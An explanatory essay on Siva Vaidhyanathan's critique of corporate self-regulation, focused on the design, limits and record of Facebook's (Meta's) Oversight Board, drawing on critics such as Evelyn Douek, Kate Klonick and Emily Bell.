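# Siva Vaidhyanathan on why technology companies cannot regulate themselves: Facebook's Oversight Board and AI safety commitments

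## Vaidhyanathan's case against corporate self-regulation

Siva Vaidhyanathan, a cultural historian and professor of media studies at the University of Virginia, writes about the power of large internet companies. His two main books on the subject are *The Googlization of Everything* (2011) and *Antisocial Media* (2018), which is about Facebook. In this work he argues against self-regulation, meaning rules and oversight that a company or industry sets for itself, with no legal power behind them. He holds that self-regulation cannot check a company's power, even when the people behind it are sincere, and that government has to do it. A prominent example of self-regulation is Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company created and funds to review some of its decisions about users' posts. The safety promises that AI companies now make raise the same issue.

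*The Last of the Unicorns*, Gorwa's (2019) review of *Antisocial Media*, describes Vaidhyanathan as an optimist about technology in the 1990s who came to distrust the big platforms sooner than most. His mentor at New York University was the media theorist Neil Postman, a technology sceptic. Vaidhyanathan began his book on Google in 2007, wanting readers to see Google as "a mere company rather than as a force for good".

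### Google and the trust in good companies

Vaidhyanathan's essay "Can Google Do No Evil?", published in The Chronicle Review on May 1, 2011, was about Google's slogan at the time, "Don't be evil". He wrote that the public's belief in such a pledge "has done us great harm". Free Government Information's *Siva Vaidhyanathan on Google* reproduces the passage. He was criticizing corporate social responsibility, the idea that companies will serve the public good by choice. In his view, it had persuaded Americans that market actors could police themselves, and people who believe that see little need for a regulator.

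His main illustration is an exchange at the Aspen Ideas Festival in 2009. The radio journalist Brian Lehrer asked Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, whether the company might grow so big that it needed regulation as a public utility. The audience laughed. Lehrer persisted, pointing out that banks had needed smarter regulation than they got. Schmidt answered that the values a company starts with define it, whoever leads it later. *Search and Destroy* (Petersen, 2011), a review of the Google book, recounts the scene and Vaidhyanathan's reply. Part of that reply was that Google already spent millions of dollars a year complying with copyright, patent, antitrust and other law. Since Google was already regulated, the dispute was over which rules should apply and who should write them. Laughter at a gathering of the business elite is weak evidence of what the wider public believed, but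 it illustrates how a question about regulation can sound like a joke when a company's good character seems to settle the matter.

Vaidhyanathan argues that companies came to enjoy that trust because of what he calls "public failure". On his blog for the book, The Googlization of Everything (2009), he contrasted this with market failure. In a public failure, the state withdraws money and commitment from a public good, and an ambitious firm takes over the service and turns it to its own advantage. His favourite case was Google Books, the company's project to scan millions of library volumes. Governments could have paid libraries and universities to build a shared digital collection, on the model of the publicly funded Human Genome Project, but they did not, and Google took on the work. Petersen reports that Vaidhyanathan read Hurricane Katrina the same way. He argued that Walmart responded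 better than the federal emergency agency because the White House had put a crony in charge of the agency, and that the episode did not show that companies are naturally superior.

Each such case makes companies look capable and government look useless, so the public turns to a company again the next time. Eventually the idea of the state guiding things toward the public good becomes "impossible to imagine, let alone propose", a phrase from the book that Evgeny Morozov quoted in *Google and the technocratic conscience* in The New Republic.

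*Antisocial Media* extends the critique from one company to American business thinking in general. Vaidhyanathan compares two philosophies of corporate leadership. The economist Milton Friedman held that a company's only duty is to its bottom line, while John Mackey, the founder of the grocery chain Whole Foods, held that companies win customers by having a more generous mission. Vaidhyanathan puts Facebook firmly in Mackey's camp. Kennedy (2018), in *Facing up to the damage wrought by Facebook*, explains that Vaidhyanathan rejects both philosophies because neither leaves elected government anything to do. Under Friedman's, a company owes the public nothing, and under Mackey's, it owes good works of its own choosing.

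Vaidhyanathan told Lofthouse (2018), in *The Coming War over Social Media*, that "moral rectitude within a company is really corrosive" because a company that keeps professing good intentions soon comes to think itself incapable of harm. In a conversation published in *Fixing the Social Media Machine* (Carlson, 2022), he argued that corporate social responsibility asks executives to benefit society, but Facebook's executives sincerely think they already do, so the appeal gives them no reason to change. He also expected little from reformers inside the company, because he thought the employees who rise far enough to change anything mostly share that belief.

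In the same conversation, Vaidhyanathan said that corporate social responsibility is popular mainly because of a widespread loss of faith in government. His 2011 claim had the causation running the other way, with trust in companies weakening the case for regulation. Both can be true, and each effect can reinforce the other. If so, corporate promises are a symptom of lost faith in government as well as a cause of weak regulation, and showing that one of them is hollow would not by itself restore regulation.

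### Why good intentions do not help

Vaidhyanathan's fullest short statement of the argument is an interview he gave in 2018 to ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog on competition, the week after Facebook's shares fell 20 percent in a day. He attributed the company's troubles to the combination of three features. The first is its scale, then 2.2 billion users. The second is algorithmic amplification, in which software shows some posts to more people, usually because they draw more reactions. Posts with the strongest emotional pull draw the most. The third is an advertising system that is cheap and precise enough to carry propaganda unnoticed and that also takes money from newspapers and broadcasters.

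The features reinforce one another because Facebook uses the same record of users' behaviour to target advertisements and select posts, and has too many users for anyone to supervise the result. In a 2019 Guardian column, which Gulf News ran as *Why regulating Facebook should be a top global challenge*, Vaidhyanathan concluded that privacy violations and the spread of hate speech are Facebook "working as designed" rather than malfunctions.

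He does not lay the argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Facebook's harms come from scale, amplification and advertising together, so a fix that leaves all three in place will not remove them. This is a claim about causes.
2. The company cannot filter out the harm afterwards, because no workforce and no software can judge what 2.2 billion people post. This is a claim about capacity.
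3. The company will not shrink itself or collect less data, because its executives answer to shareholders. This is a claim about incentives.
4. A firm that gives up surveillance advertising on its own loses ground to rivals that keep it. This too is about incentives.
5. So the changes a company picks for itself will be cosmetic, and a real limit has to come from outside.

Vaidhyanathan's case against self-regulation does not depend on Facebook's leaders acting in bad faith. "I think they mean well," he said, adding that they would not face the fact that "the problem with Facebook is Facebook".

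Vaidhyanathan's claim about capacity concerns content moderation, the work of deciding which posts to remove, keep or restrict. He counted almost 200 languages in use on Facebook and thought it impossible to build software that could account for the context of each. Hiring human moderators is also difficult. In Myanmar, Facebook was looking for Burmese speakers to catch propaganda against the Rohingya minority, but he said most of the country's Buddhist majority supported the genocide. The people willing to do the work might well be dissidents, whom Facebook would then have to protect from their own government.

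This is also the part of the argument most likely to become outdated, because it includes a 2018 judgement that artificial intelligence could not be subtle enough for the job. Better software weakens this part of the argument but does not change the incentives. If nobody can supervise billions of people's posts, neither can a government agency, which helps explain why most of Vaidhyanathan's remedies target the company's size and its data.

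Vaidhyanathan overstates executives' legal duty to shareholders. He told ProMarket that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, could not voluntarily break up the company without violating a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in the owners' interest. But American courts give directors wide discretion over business strategy, and companies fairly often choose to split up. Vaidhyanathan's argument does not depend on this legal point. In a January 2021 essay for The New Republic, he made the plainer claim that "there is no incentive for any tech oligopoly to stop", because the present arrangement is so profitable.

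Vaidhyanathan made his point about rivals using the Wall Street Journal as his example, not Facebook, after the interviewer remarked that every company now tracks its users. The paper had done the best reporting on surveillance advertising while closely profiling its own subscribers. If he ran it, he said, he could not in good conscience propose anything else: "That would be unilateral disarmament." A newspaper in a crowded advertising market does risk losing ground to rivals if it stops tracking readers. Facebook, which by his own account had almost no serious competition, had much less to fear from restraint, apart from the lost revenue. The point about rivals is strongest in an industry where several firms of similar strength are racing one another.

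### The remedies and their critics

Vaidhyanathan grew more radical between the two books. In the opening chapter of *The Googlization of Everything* (2011), he asked how, "if at all", to regulate Google, which had become the Web's regulator, and he declined to recommend breaking it up. He thought the company was too new for old precedents to apply and that each of its ventures should be judged separately. Petersen found it odd that a book so concerned with regulation discussed so few specific forms of it. In *Antisocial Media* (2018), Vaidhyanathan wrote, "The United States should break up Facebook" (quoted in Front Porch Republic).

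A break-up would separate Facebook from Instagram, WhatsApp and the virtual-reality company Oculus. Each resulting firm would hold less data about its users, and people or advertisers who disliked Facebook could leave for a service it did not own. Vaidhyanathan told ProMarket that, as things stood, moving to Instagram was only "moving from Facebook A to Facebook B". He doubted that American courts would order a break-up in his lifetime, so he placed what hope he had in a data protection law like Europe's. He was not confident of that either, because telephone companies and every newspaper that depends on advertising would have reason to oppose it.

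His doubts about the courts have held up so far. In November 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, ruled that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had no illegal monopoly in social networking because it competes with YouTube and TikTok. The Federal Trade Commission, which brought the case, announced an appeal two months later, as Bloomberg Law reported in *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). It was still asking to revive the case in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). If Meta does face such strong rivals, the legal ground for a break-up is gone, but the worry about unilateral disarmament fits the company better than it did in 2018.

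Vaidhyanathan proposes two further measures in his New Republic essay. The first is a tax on data collection, which would make a harmful but legal activity more expensive, as taxes on cigarettes and liquor do. He expects advertisers to bear the cost and some of them to return to less intrusive outlets such as the local paper. The second would confine targeted digital political ads to the district where the race takes place, and every voter there would see the same ones. At present, a candidate can send contradictory messages to two people in the same house, and hardly anyone can notice.

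Stoll objected to an earlier version of the advertising proposal on free-speech grounds in *In Debate Over Political Speech Online, Facebook Has the Constitution on Its Side* (2019). Stoll argued that politicians have always tailored their messages, through direct mail to parents or recorded calls to union members, and that the remedy for misleading speech is more speech. Stoll also cited New York Times v. Sullivan, in which the Supreme Court protected a civil rights advertisement that contained errors, and asked whether its sponsors should have had to pay to reach segregationists too. That example does not apply to the later, narrower proposal, because the Sullivan advertisement was not about a race for office. The comparison with direct mail is harder to answer. Vaidhyanathan states that a rule tied to districts would not violate the First Amendment, but does not explain why Congress may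 restrict targeting online while leaving it unrestricted in direct mail.

Vaidhyanathan wrote in The New Republic that breaking up Facebook and making it more liable for failing to keep users safe would be "necessary, but insufficient", since splitting the company could simply produce three dangerous services. He thinks the deeper damage is that the public is slowly losing its ability to tell what is true and to deliberate. To repair it, he proposes decades of reinvestment in libraries, schools, universities and public broadcasting, though he concedes that the plan may seem "mushy and ill-defined". Sacasas, in *How Facebook Deforms Us*, thinks that if Vaidhyanathan is right about what Facebook does to people, it will wear down those institutions faster than anyone can rebuild them.

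Gorwa, by contrast, finds the remedies too few because the diagnosis is too bleak. Gorwa argues that *Antisocial Media* blames a single company for problems with many causes, including a deliberately permissive American government, and treats as settled several matters that researchers still dispute, such as whether "filter bubbles" exist and how much Russian interference affected the 2016 election. A reader who accepts the book's diagnosis will naturally conclude that little can be done.

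Gorwa's alternative starts from Vaidhyanathan's own remark that Facebook is "just another normal sleazy American company". Outside pressure has forced normal companies to change before. Nestlé changed how it marketed infant formula in poor countries after more than a decade of research, a seven-year international boycott and the rise of a cross-border network of campaigners.

The comparison is useful, but it does not support self-regulation, since Nestlé changed only under sustained outside pressure. Gorwa also acknowledges that formula marketing was not a core feature of Nestlé's business, whereas targeted advertising is how Facebook makes its money. The case does challenge Vaidhyanathan's view of where outside pressure can come from. He dismisses a boycott of Facebook because users are not its customers and are too many to organise. In a talk reported in Harvard Law School's *The politics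 of Facebook and what to do about it*, he said that "as citizens, we do" have influence, meaning influence over legislators. Gorwa thinks organised campaigners can also put pressure on a company directly, given enough years, and points out that Facebook depends heavily on staying popular.

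## Facebook's Oversight Board and the objections to its design

The Oversight Board began with an April 2018 interview in which Zuckerberg told the news site Vox that he could imagine a structure "almost like a Supreme Court", made up of people from outside the company, with the final say on what users may post. That November he announced that Facebook would build one. *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020), by Kate Klonick, is the most detailed account of the Board's creation. Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, sat in with the company team that designed it. She was under no confidentiality agreement and took no money from Facebook. She suspected that Facebook allowed this partly because a scholarly study would lend the project legitimacy.

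The team held six workshops around the world, starting in Singapore, where guests acted as the Board and ruled on two invented cases. Facebook employees were also looking for Board members, so they sat at the tables and noted who listened well and who was willing to change their mind. Including smaller meetings, 650 people from 88 countries took part.

The founding document, Facebook's *Oversight Board Charter* (2019), followed that September. It placed a trust between the company and the Board to formally appoint and pay the members. Vox (2021) reported that Facebook funded the Board with $130 million. Facebook chose the first four members, the co-chairs, who then worked with the company to choose others. In May 2020 they announced the first 20 members, including a Nobel Prize winner and Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of The Guardian. The plan was to have about 40 members, each serving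 at most three three-year terms.

### From a removed post to a ruling

If Facebook removes a user's photograph for breaking its rule on nudity, the user appeals first to Facebook and then, if that fails, to the Board. Zuckerberg described this order in AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019). The Board picks which appeals to hear. Company representatives expected it to take dozens of high-profile cases rather than thousands, according to Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019). Five members, at least one from the region where the case arose, then decide whether the removal fits Facebook's published rules and stated values, and the panel publishes its reasons.

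If the panel sides with the user, Facebook has committed to restoring the photograph even if its own leaders disagree, unless doing so would break the law. The binding decision covers only that post. The panel can also ask Facebook to restore identical copies, which the company agreed to do where "technically and operationally feasible" (*Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board*, 2019).

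Beyond that, the Board can only advise. The panel may conclude that the nudity rule itself is badly drawn and recommend a new one, but Facebook may decline. Facebook also decides whether to apply the panel's reasoning to other people's similar photographs. Klonick reports that 95 percent of respondents to Facebook's own consultation wanted the Board to be able to recommend policy, and the company granted that power but kept control of the policy.

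### Vaidhyanathan's verdict

Vaidhyanathan responded in Wired in May 2020, within days of the announcement of the Board's members. He wrote that the Board "will have no influence over anything that really matters in the world", a line Kennedy quoted in a column for WGBH News. According to MediaPost's summary, *Media Scholar Says Facebook's Oversight Board Has No Teeth* (2020), the Board would hear only appeals about posts that Facebook had removed, and "only a fraction of those appeals". It could do nothing about harmful posts that Facebook keeps and promotes. Kennedy also quoted Vaidhyanathan as saying that the Board would have no authority over advertising or the surveillance that makes the advertising valuable and, "most importantly", no say over the algorithms. In The New Republic in January 2021, Vaidhyanathan called the Board "largely symbolic" because it could not order Facebook to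 clean up its service.

He was right about the fraction. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2019) reports in *Facebook's "Oversight Board"* that Facebook received nearly 25 million requests for appeal in the first quarter of 2019. At that rate, a Board that heard fifty cases a year would take about one appeal in two million.

### What the Board could not review

Douek had criticised the board's narrow remit months before Vaidhyanathan did, and in more detail. Facebook had barred the board from reviewing how it ranks posts or applies its rules on political advertising. Douek argued that both are forms of content moderation, and that Facebook may have excluded them because they are so closely tied to its revenue. Authoritarian rulers often limit their courts in a similar way, leaving judges fairly independent but keeping them away from the issues that matter most to the regime.

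Douek also pointed out that Facebook can bypass the Board by demoting a post until almost nobody sees it, instead of removing it. Facebook doesn't tell users when it does this, so they have nothing to appeal, and the Board never learns of the case. Facebook can also avoid the Board through local law. The Board cannot restore a post if doing so would be illegal, and Douek warned that Facebook might be the one to decide which removals the law required.

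Even so, Douek thought the Board worth having. It could hear too few cases for correcting individual mistakes to be its main use, but one well-chosen case can expose a bad rule. Facebook's hate-speech policy once defined protected groups so rigidly that moderators removed attacks on "white men" but left up attacks on "black children". A panel that heard such a case could publicly explain what was wrong with the definition and push a slow-moving company to fix it. Lawyers call this weak-form review, in which a court points out a problem but leaves the final decision to the people who write the rules. Douek thought this might suit online speech better than a court that makes the final decision itself, since the rules have to change quickly. On that view, the Board's advisory recommendations could matter more than its binding decisions.

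This does show that Vaidhyanathan slightly overstated the case in writing that the Board "can't say anything" about harmful posts that stay up. Its advice on a rule can affect posts it never reviews, and Facebook could also ask it for guidance on policy. In April 2021 Facebook began letting users appeal its decisions to leave posts up, as reported in The Guardian's *Facebook has beefed up its 'oversight board'*. But the guidance concerns Facebook's content policies, and under the charter the Board has "no authority or powers beyond those expressly defined", as quoted in FIPP's *6 questions about Facebook's planned oversight body* (2019). Vaidhyanathan traces the harm to Facebook's scale, amplification and advertising, and Douek's defence doesn't show that the Board has power over any of them.

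### Who controls the terms

Facebook wrote the board's charter, supplied its money, chose its first members and specified the values they had to uphold. Emily Bell, who directs a centre for digital journalism at Columbia University, pressed this point harder in *The Tow Center COVID-19 Newsletter* (2020) than Vaidhyanathan did in the published extracts of his essay. She objected that the members would not disclose their pay and that some had consulted for Facebook or led institutions that take its grants. She also thought that recruiting so many eminent people "buys up potential dissent", since they could no longer take part in an independent debate about how to regulate the company.

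The designers had anticipated some of this. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) records that, after people raised the worry in the consultation, the designers gave the trustees the power to remove members for breaching a code of conduct, but not for how they ruled. The draft charter also fixed members' pay in advance. These protections, which judges often have too, make it difficult for Facebook to punish members for unwelcome rulings. Just Security's *Evaluating Facebook's New Oversight Board for Content Moderation* called the charter "a promising start" but warned that much would depend on how the Board worked in practice.

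Klonick is more hopeful, and treats the Board as a new kind of institution that could give users a right to a fair procedure against a private company, provided it is independent of Facebook in its jurisdiction, thinking and finances. She explains that the designers found no clean way to choose members, because Facebook would have had to appoint any selection committee too, and a vote across so many languages and cultures was impractical. The plan was therefore for Facebook to choose a few people and then step back. But she reports that it did not step back on schedule. Under the charter, a committee of the Board was to choose the later members, and Facebook could only suggest names. After delays in recruiting, Facebook stayed actively involved in that stage as well, a role the charter does not mention. The lapse was small, but it came before the Board had decided any cases, and nobody outside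 the company could do anything about it.

Douek identified a more basic weakness, which is that although the trust protects individual members from Facebook, nothing stops the company from ignoring the Board's rulings or closing it down. Douek drew on the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, who points out that a ruler who can rewrite the constitution at will cannot credibly promise to obey it. Facebook's duty to its shareholders creates the same difficulty. The company can justify obeying the Board by arguing that a good reputation is profitable in the long run. But then the Board is only asking Facebook to do what already suits it, and Facebook is free to end the experiment once obedience stops being profitable. This reasoning is very close to Vaidhyanathan's argument from incentives and is Douek's most direct support for it.

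The argument is a little weaker than it seems, because a company may obey a ruling it dislikes if defying the Board in public would do more damage. That damage grows as the Board earns respect, so the promise to obey can become harder to break over time. Facebook has also not closed the Board, which in October 2026 was still publishing statements about the company's handling of elections (Oversight Board, 2026). But this pressure works best when obeying costs the company little. Restoring one photograph costs Facebook almost nothing, but changing how it ranks posts or sells advertising might cost a great deal, and the charter gives the Board no power to order such changes.

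### Single posts and the business model

Vaidhyanathan also thinks that arguing about individual posts is a mistake. In The New Republic he wrote that it matters "very little that this item or that item flowed around Facebook". Liberals collected examples of odious posts that the company had kept, and Republicans collected posts that it had supposedly censored. In 2020 both presidential campaigns spent heavily, and almost equally, on Facebook ads. He thinks the lasting harm comes from the whole stream of material over years, which no decision about a single item can affect.

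He made the same argument when the Board ruled on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook. The Board upheld the suspension but objected that the company had no policy allowing an indefinite one, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Did the Facebook Oversight Board drop the ball on Trump?* (2021). Vaidhyanathan (2021) wrote in *Facebook is pretending it cares how its platform affects the world*, a Guardian column published on the day of the ruling, that Trump had gained more from Facebook by organising supporters and raising money than by posting. The distinction between posting and these other uses is clearer in an ordinary case about one post than in a case about a whole account, because someone who loses an account can no longer organise supporters through it.

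Douek's work suggests a good reply, that somebody has to decide these disputes whatever the business model. Holocaust denial is a crime in several countries and legal in the United States, and software cannot determine which approach a global platform should take. Douek hoped that people who lose an argument would accept a rule more readily if they had seen the reasons for it, but did not expect any board to settle such questions to everyone's satisfaction. Vaidhyanathan's remedies would not solve the problem. If the government broke up Facebook, each new company would still have to decide what to do about Holocaust denial, and its users would still want somewhere to appeal.

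Whether the Board is a distraction therefore depends on its political effect, and in particular on whether it makes regulation less likely. Douek listed four things that Facebook stood to gain from restraining itself:

- More legitimacy with users and advertisers. In a 2019 Pew survey, only 31 percent of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in social media companies to decide which offensive posts to remove.
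- A chance to stave off regulation, or to shape whatever regulation comes.
- Someone else to take the blame for divisive decisions.
- Help in catching its own moderators' mistakes.

Klonick's similar list of possible motives includes goodwill, public relations and the need for a scapegoat. Klonick suggests that all of them may ultimately be economic, since people who trust Facebook stay on the site and see its advertisements.

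Douek cites findings by political scientists that even modest voluntary steps by companies can prevent much stricter public rules. After Facebook, Google and Twitter introduced their own tools for showing who pays for political advertisements, the Honest Ads Act, a bill to make such disclosure compulsory, made little progress in Congress, even though journalists kept finding faults in Facebook's tools. That is weak evidence by itself, because most bills in Congress fail. Stronger evidence comes from France, where a 2019 report commissioned by the government recommended building on the platforms' self-regulation and cited the progress that Facebook and others had made in the previous twelve months.

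Bell made the political point more bluntly, writing that the Board "gives lawmakers an excuse not to regulate". In an interview quoted on the blog ayjay, Vaidhyanathan similarly described a separate Facebook transparency effort as an attempt to "head off regulation", and said there was "no one to punish Facebook if Facebook fails".

Douek used the example of restaurants and hotels that lobbied for civil rights legislation in the segregated United States to explain how a company can benefit from handing over a decision. Turning away Black customers cost these businesses money, but an owner who desegregated alone risked a backlash from white neighbours. Once the law required desegregation, owners could say they were just complying. Douek expected Facebook to use the Board's rulings in the same way. The comparison also supports Vaidhyanathan's argument, because those businesses wanted a law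 that would bind their competitors too, and a panel appointed by one hotel could not have done that.

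## What the Oversight Board has done since 2020

The Oversight Board chose its first cases in October 2020 and began publishing decisions in January 2021. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has widened the Board's powers several times since Vaidhyanathan dismissed them.

In April 2021, users gained the right to appeal against Facebook's decision to leave a post up, which dealt directly with one of his complaints. The Board could now order the company to take a harmful post down, though it rarely did so at first. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, found only three such orders up to June 2023. One concerned a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. In every other case where the Board changed the outcome, it restored a post. In a more recent decision, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s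 Immigration Views*, the Board ordered the removal of a deepfake of a local politician that contained hate speech against refugees.

In 2026 the Board also began a trial of reviewing Meta's decisions to disable accounts. By June it was complaining of "due process concerns" about how the company bans people, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). But these extensions do not cover advertising and amplification, which Vaidhyanathan thought mattered most. In 2024 Douek still listed both among the things the Board could not review, and saw few signs of that changing. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's account of its first five years, describes the additions as warning screens, the Threads app and accounts.

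### Could the Board review the algorithms anyway?

*The Oversight Board's Dormant Power to Review Facebook's Algorithms*, an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that the Board has had the power to review those algorithms from the start. Under the charter, Facebook must supply information "reasonably required for the board to make a decision", and the bylaws let the Board ask about a post's "engagement and reach". The harm a post does depends partly on how many people see it, which depends on Facebook's ranking software, so the essay concludes that the Board needs to see how that software works.

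The essay also argues that the Board can recommend changes to the software. The charter lets the Board advise on "content policies" but does not define the term. A ranking algorithm is a set of rules about what people see, and Facebook demotes some posts for much the same reasons it removes others. One of the Board's first cases, about a breast cancer awareness post that Facebook had wrongly removed, is a precedent of sorts, because the Board recommended that the company improve its automatic image detection.

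In March 2021 a Facebook spokesperson said that ranking algorithms were outside the scope of appeals and that the company did not plan to refer any cases about them. But Board member John Samples believed the Board could comment on algorithms in its recommendations, and fellow member Alan Rusbridger expected the Board to ask to see "the algorithm" at some point.

The essay's reading of "content policies" is plausible, but it relies on resolving doubtful wording in the Board's favour, and the charter gives the Board only the powers it expressly defines. The bigger obstacle is practical, because the bylaws allow Facebook to withhold information that it decides a case does not require, and the Board cannot challenge that decision in court.

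### The Trump ruling

On January 6, 2021, while rioters were inside the US Capitol, President Trump posted a video and then a written statement. He told the rioters to go home, but praised them and repeated his claim that the election had been stolen. Facebook removed both posts and blocked him for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely, and two weeks later it asked the Board whether it had been right to block him.

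*Former President Trump's suspension*, the Oversight Board's May ruling, upheld the suspension because both posts had broken the rule against praising people engaged in violence. But the Board rejected the indefinite penalty and gave Facebook six months to set a proper one. It accused the company of trying "to avoid its responsibilities" by imposing a vague penalty and then asking the Board to resolve the matter. Critics had expected the Board to take the blame for Facebook's most divisive decisions, but it refused to do so in its most famous case.

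Facebook also refused to answer some of the Board's questions. CJR's *Facebook Oversight Board punts on Donald Trump ban* (2021) lists them. They included how the news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, whether the company had studied this, and whether the suspension affected advertisers' ability to target his followers. The Board wrote that without the answers, it was difficult to judge whether milder measures taken earlier might have been enough. It knew Trump had 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram, but not how far the software had spread his posts.

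In June 2021 Facebook set Trump's suspension at two years, after which it would let him back if he no longer posed "a serious risk to public safety". It restored his accounts in early 2023. The Board had also recommended an open review of how Facebook's design and policies might have contributed to the false story of a stolen election and to the violence of January 6. Douek reports that the company refused to take this up in any meaningful way.

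The Board does not appear to have reviewed the ranking of the news feed since 2020. The algorithms discussed in its five-year account are classifiers, which predict whether a post breaks the rules. Even for these, the Board says Meta has not fully met its requests to explain how certain the software must be before it removes a post without human review.

### Independent but cautious

The sceptics were mostly wrong about the narrower worry that Facebook would control the people judging it. In the breast cancer case, Facebook argued that the Board should drop the case because the company had already restored the post. The Board refused because Facebook could otherwise escape review by correcting any mistake the Board found. In another case, the Board overturned a decision because Facebook's rule did not comply with international human rights law, which the charter never told the Board to apply.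 The Board has also publicly reprimanded the company for giving it misleading answers. Douek concludes that Meta has not captured the Board.

Douek criticizes the Board for avoiding the hardest questions, and the Trump ruling is the main example. The Board existed to make that kind of decision, yet it sent the choice of penalty back to the company. When Meta asked in 2022 whether it should keep removing false claims about COVID-19, the Board took nine months to reply that Meta should keep removing them for now and start reassessing each of the 80 claims. In a case about Meta's ban on images of women's nipples, the Board told the company to work out clear criteria that respected human rights.

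Douek attributes this to the Board's position between Meta, which can end it, and the public, whose respect gives it whatever influence it has. If the Board makes no decision, there is nothing for Meta to defy or the public to object to. But Jameel Jaffer of the Knight First Amendment Institute, quoted by CJR, thought the Board was right to leave the final responsibility with Facebook in the Trump case. That defence is harder to apply to the COVID-19 case, in which Meta asked for advice on a policy and the Board suggested consulting more people.

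### Counting the Board's influence

The Board received an average of 3,537 appeals a day in 2022, or about 1.3 million over the year. It presents such figures as proof of demand. Douek compares them with the 35.6 million pieces of content a day that Meta reported acting on late that year, which works out to about one appeal to the Board for every 10,000 actions. Only 2.5 percent of the users who appealed to Meta then appealed to the Board.

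Very few appeals to the Board got a ruling. In its first three years, the Board issued 45 decisions with more than 20 part-time members on six-figure salaries. The nine justices of the US Supreme Court issued full opinions in 60 cases in a single term. Meta had by then committed $280 million, so money was not the problem. Yet the Board dropped its plan for 40 members and announced in 2023 that the best number was 26. It had 21 in late 2025.

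The Board also reported overturning Meta 70 percent of the time in its first year. That figure overstates how much the two disagreed, because Meta often reviews a post again after the Board selects it, admits a mistake and reverses itself, and the Board still counts the case as overturned. In 2022 Meta conceded error in 32 of the 50 cases the Board shortlisted.

The Board claims most of its influence through its recommendations. Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), which was written for Meta. The Board says that Meta has implemented 75 percent of the more than 300 recommendations it has issued. The Board's staff assess this with their own method rather than taking Meta's word, but the proof they ask for still comes from Meta. Meta keeps a separate tally. In an appendix covering the second half of 2025, it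 listed 21 of 89 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term, and planned no further updates on the other two.

Both organisations benefit from a high implementation rate, and Douek shows that the labels can overstate what Meta has done. When the Board asked Meta to increase its spending on digital literacy, Meta promised to continue rolling out its existing programmes and recorded the recommendation as implemented in full. A percentage also gives every recommendation equal weight. Meta translated the rules into Punjabi but did not investigate its role in January 6, and the percentage counts these two recommendations equally.

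Some of the changes were still substantial. Meta agreed to tell users when it removes their posts at a government's request. It also commissioned an outside review of its moderation in Israel and Palestine, which found unintentional bias that harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. Campaigners had pressed for action on both issues for years without success. The Board also examined cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before Meta removed them, which left some rule-breaking posts up for weeks or months. After the Board made 32 recommendations, Meta reported that the time to resolve most of these reviews had fallen by 96 percent. Douek's early hope that the Board's advice would matter more than its binding decisions looks well founded.

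It is harder to establish whether users are better off. In 2024, Douek complained that the Board measured its effect on Meta and not on the world. The Board has since published some figures on its wider effect. After Meta stopped treating an Iranian protest slogan against the country's supreme leader as a threat, Instagram posts containing it rose by 29 percent across the same set of accounts, pages and groups. After Meta relaxed its rule on "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely meaning "martyr", the number of widely viewed posts using it rose by 19.5 percent. These figures measure speech, which is an improvement on counting changes to Meta's rules. But they only compare posts before and after each change, and the news also affects how often people post a protest slogan or write about martyrs.

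### The changes of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it was broadly loosening its moderation. In the United States, it replaced fact-checking by outside organisations with Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts. It also dropped its bans on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women "household objects or property", according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Its software would stop searching for less severe violations and focus on material such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Zuckerberg said the old system had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company gave no error rates.

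The charter allows Meta to ask the Board for policy advice but does not require it to. The Board's five-year account, published that December, does not discuss the January changes or mention any consultation before them. The Board responded in April 2025 by attaching 17 recommendations about the overhaul to a group of case decisions and calling for better enforcement of the rules on bullying and harassment. Its position was awkward because most of its own rulings had also found that Meta removed too much content.

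Meta decided for itself to adopt Community Notes, and later asked the Board for advice on extending them to other countries. CNET's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026) reported that the Board's criticisms, published in March 2026, suggested the notes were not an effective substitute for fact-checking. By then the American fact-checking programme had been gone for a year.

Over four years the Board had persuaded Meta to make many separate improvements, but the company could still rewrite its approach in one announcement. This is the strongest evidence for Vaidhyanathan's view of the Board.

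The Board was still objecting in October 2026, when its co-chairs criticised Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and of "No Kings", an Instagram account linked to the anti-Trump protest movement. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) describes a series of failures involving political accounts in the United States and Brazil. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). After an earlier case in Brazil, in 2023, the Board had told Meta to develop a framework for protecting elections. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had done so, and the Board counts this reform among its successes. The new failures do not prove the framework useless, but they are a reason not to assume that implementing it solved the problem.

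### Money and the Board's future

Meta pays the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back committed money over a ruling it dislikes, though it can decline to commit more. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* then reported, from unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the funding significantly in 2026, had signalled further cuts for the next two years, and might stop paying after 2028. The sources also said Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board, and that staff expected another round of layoffs.

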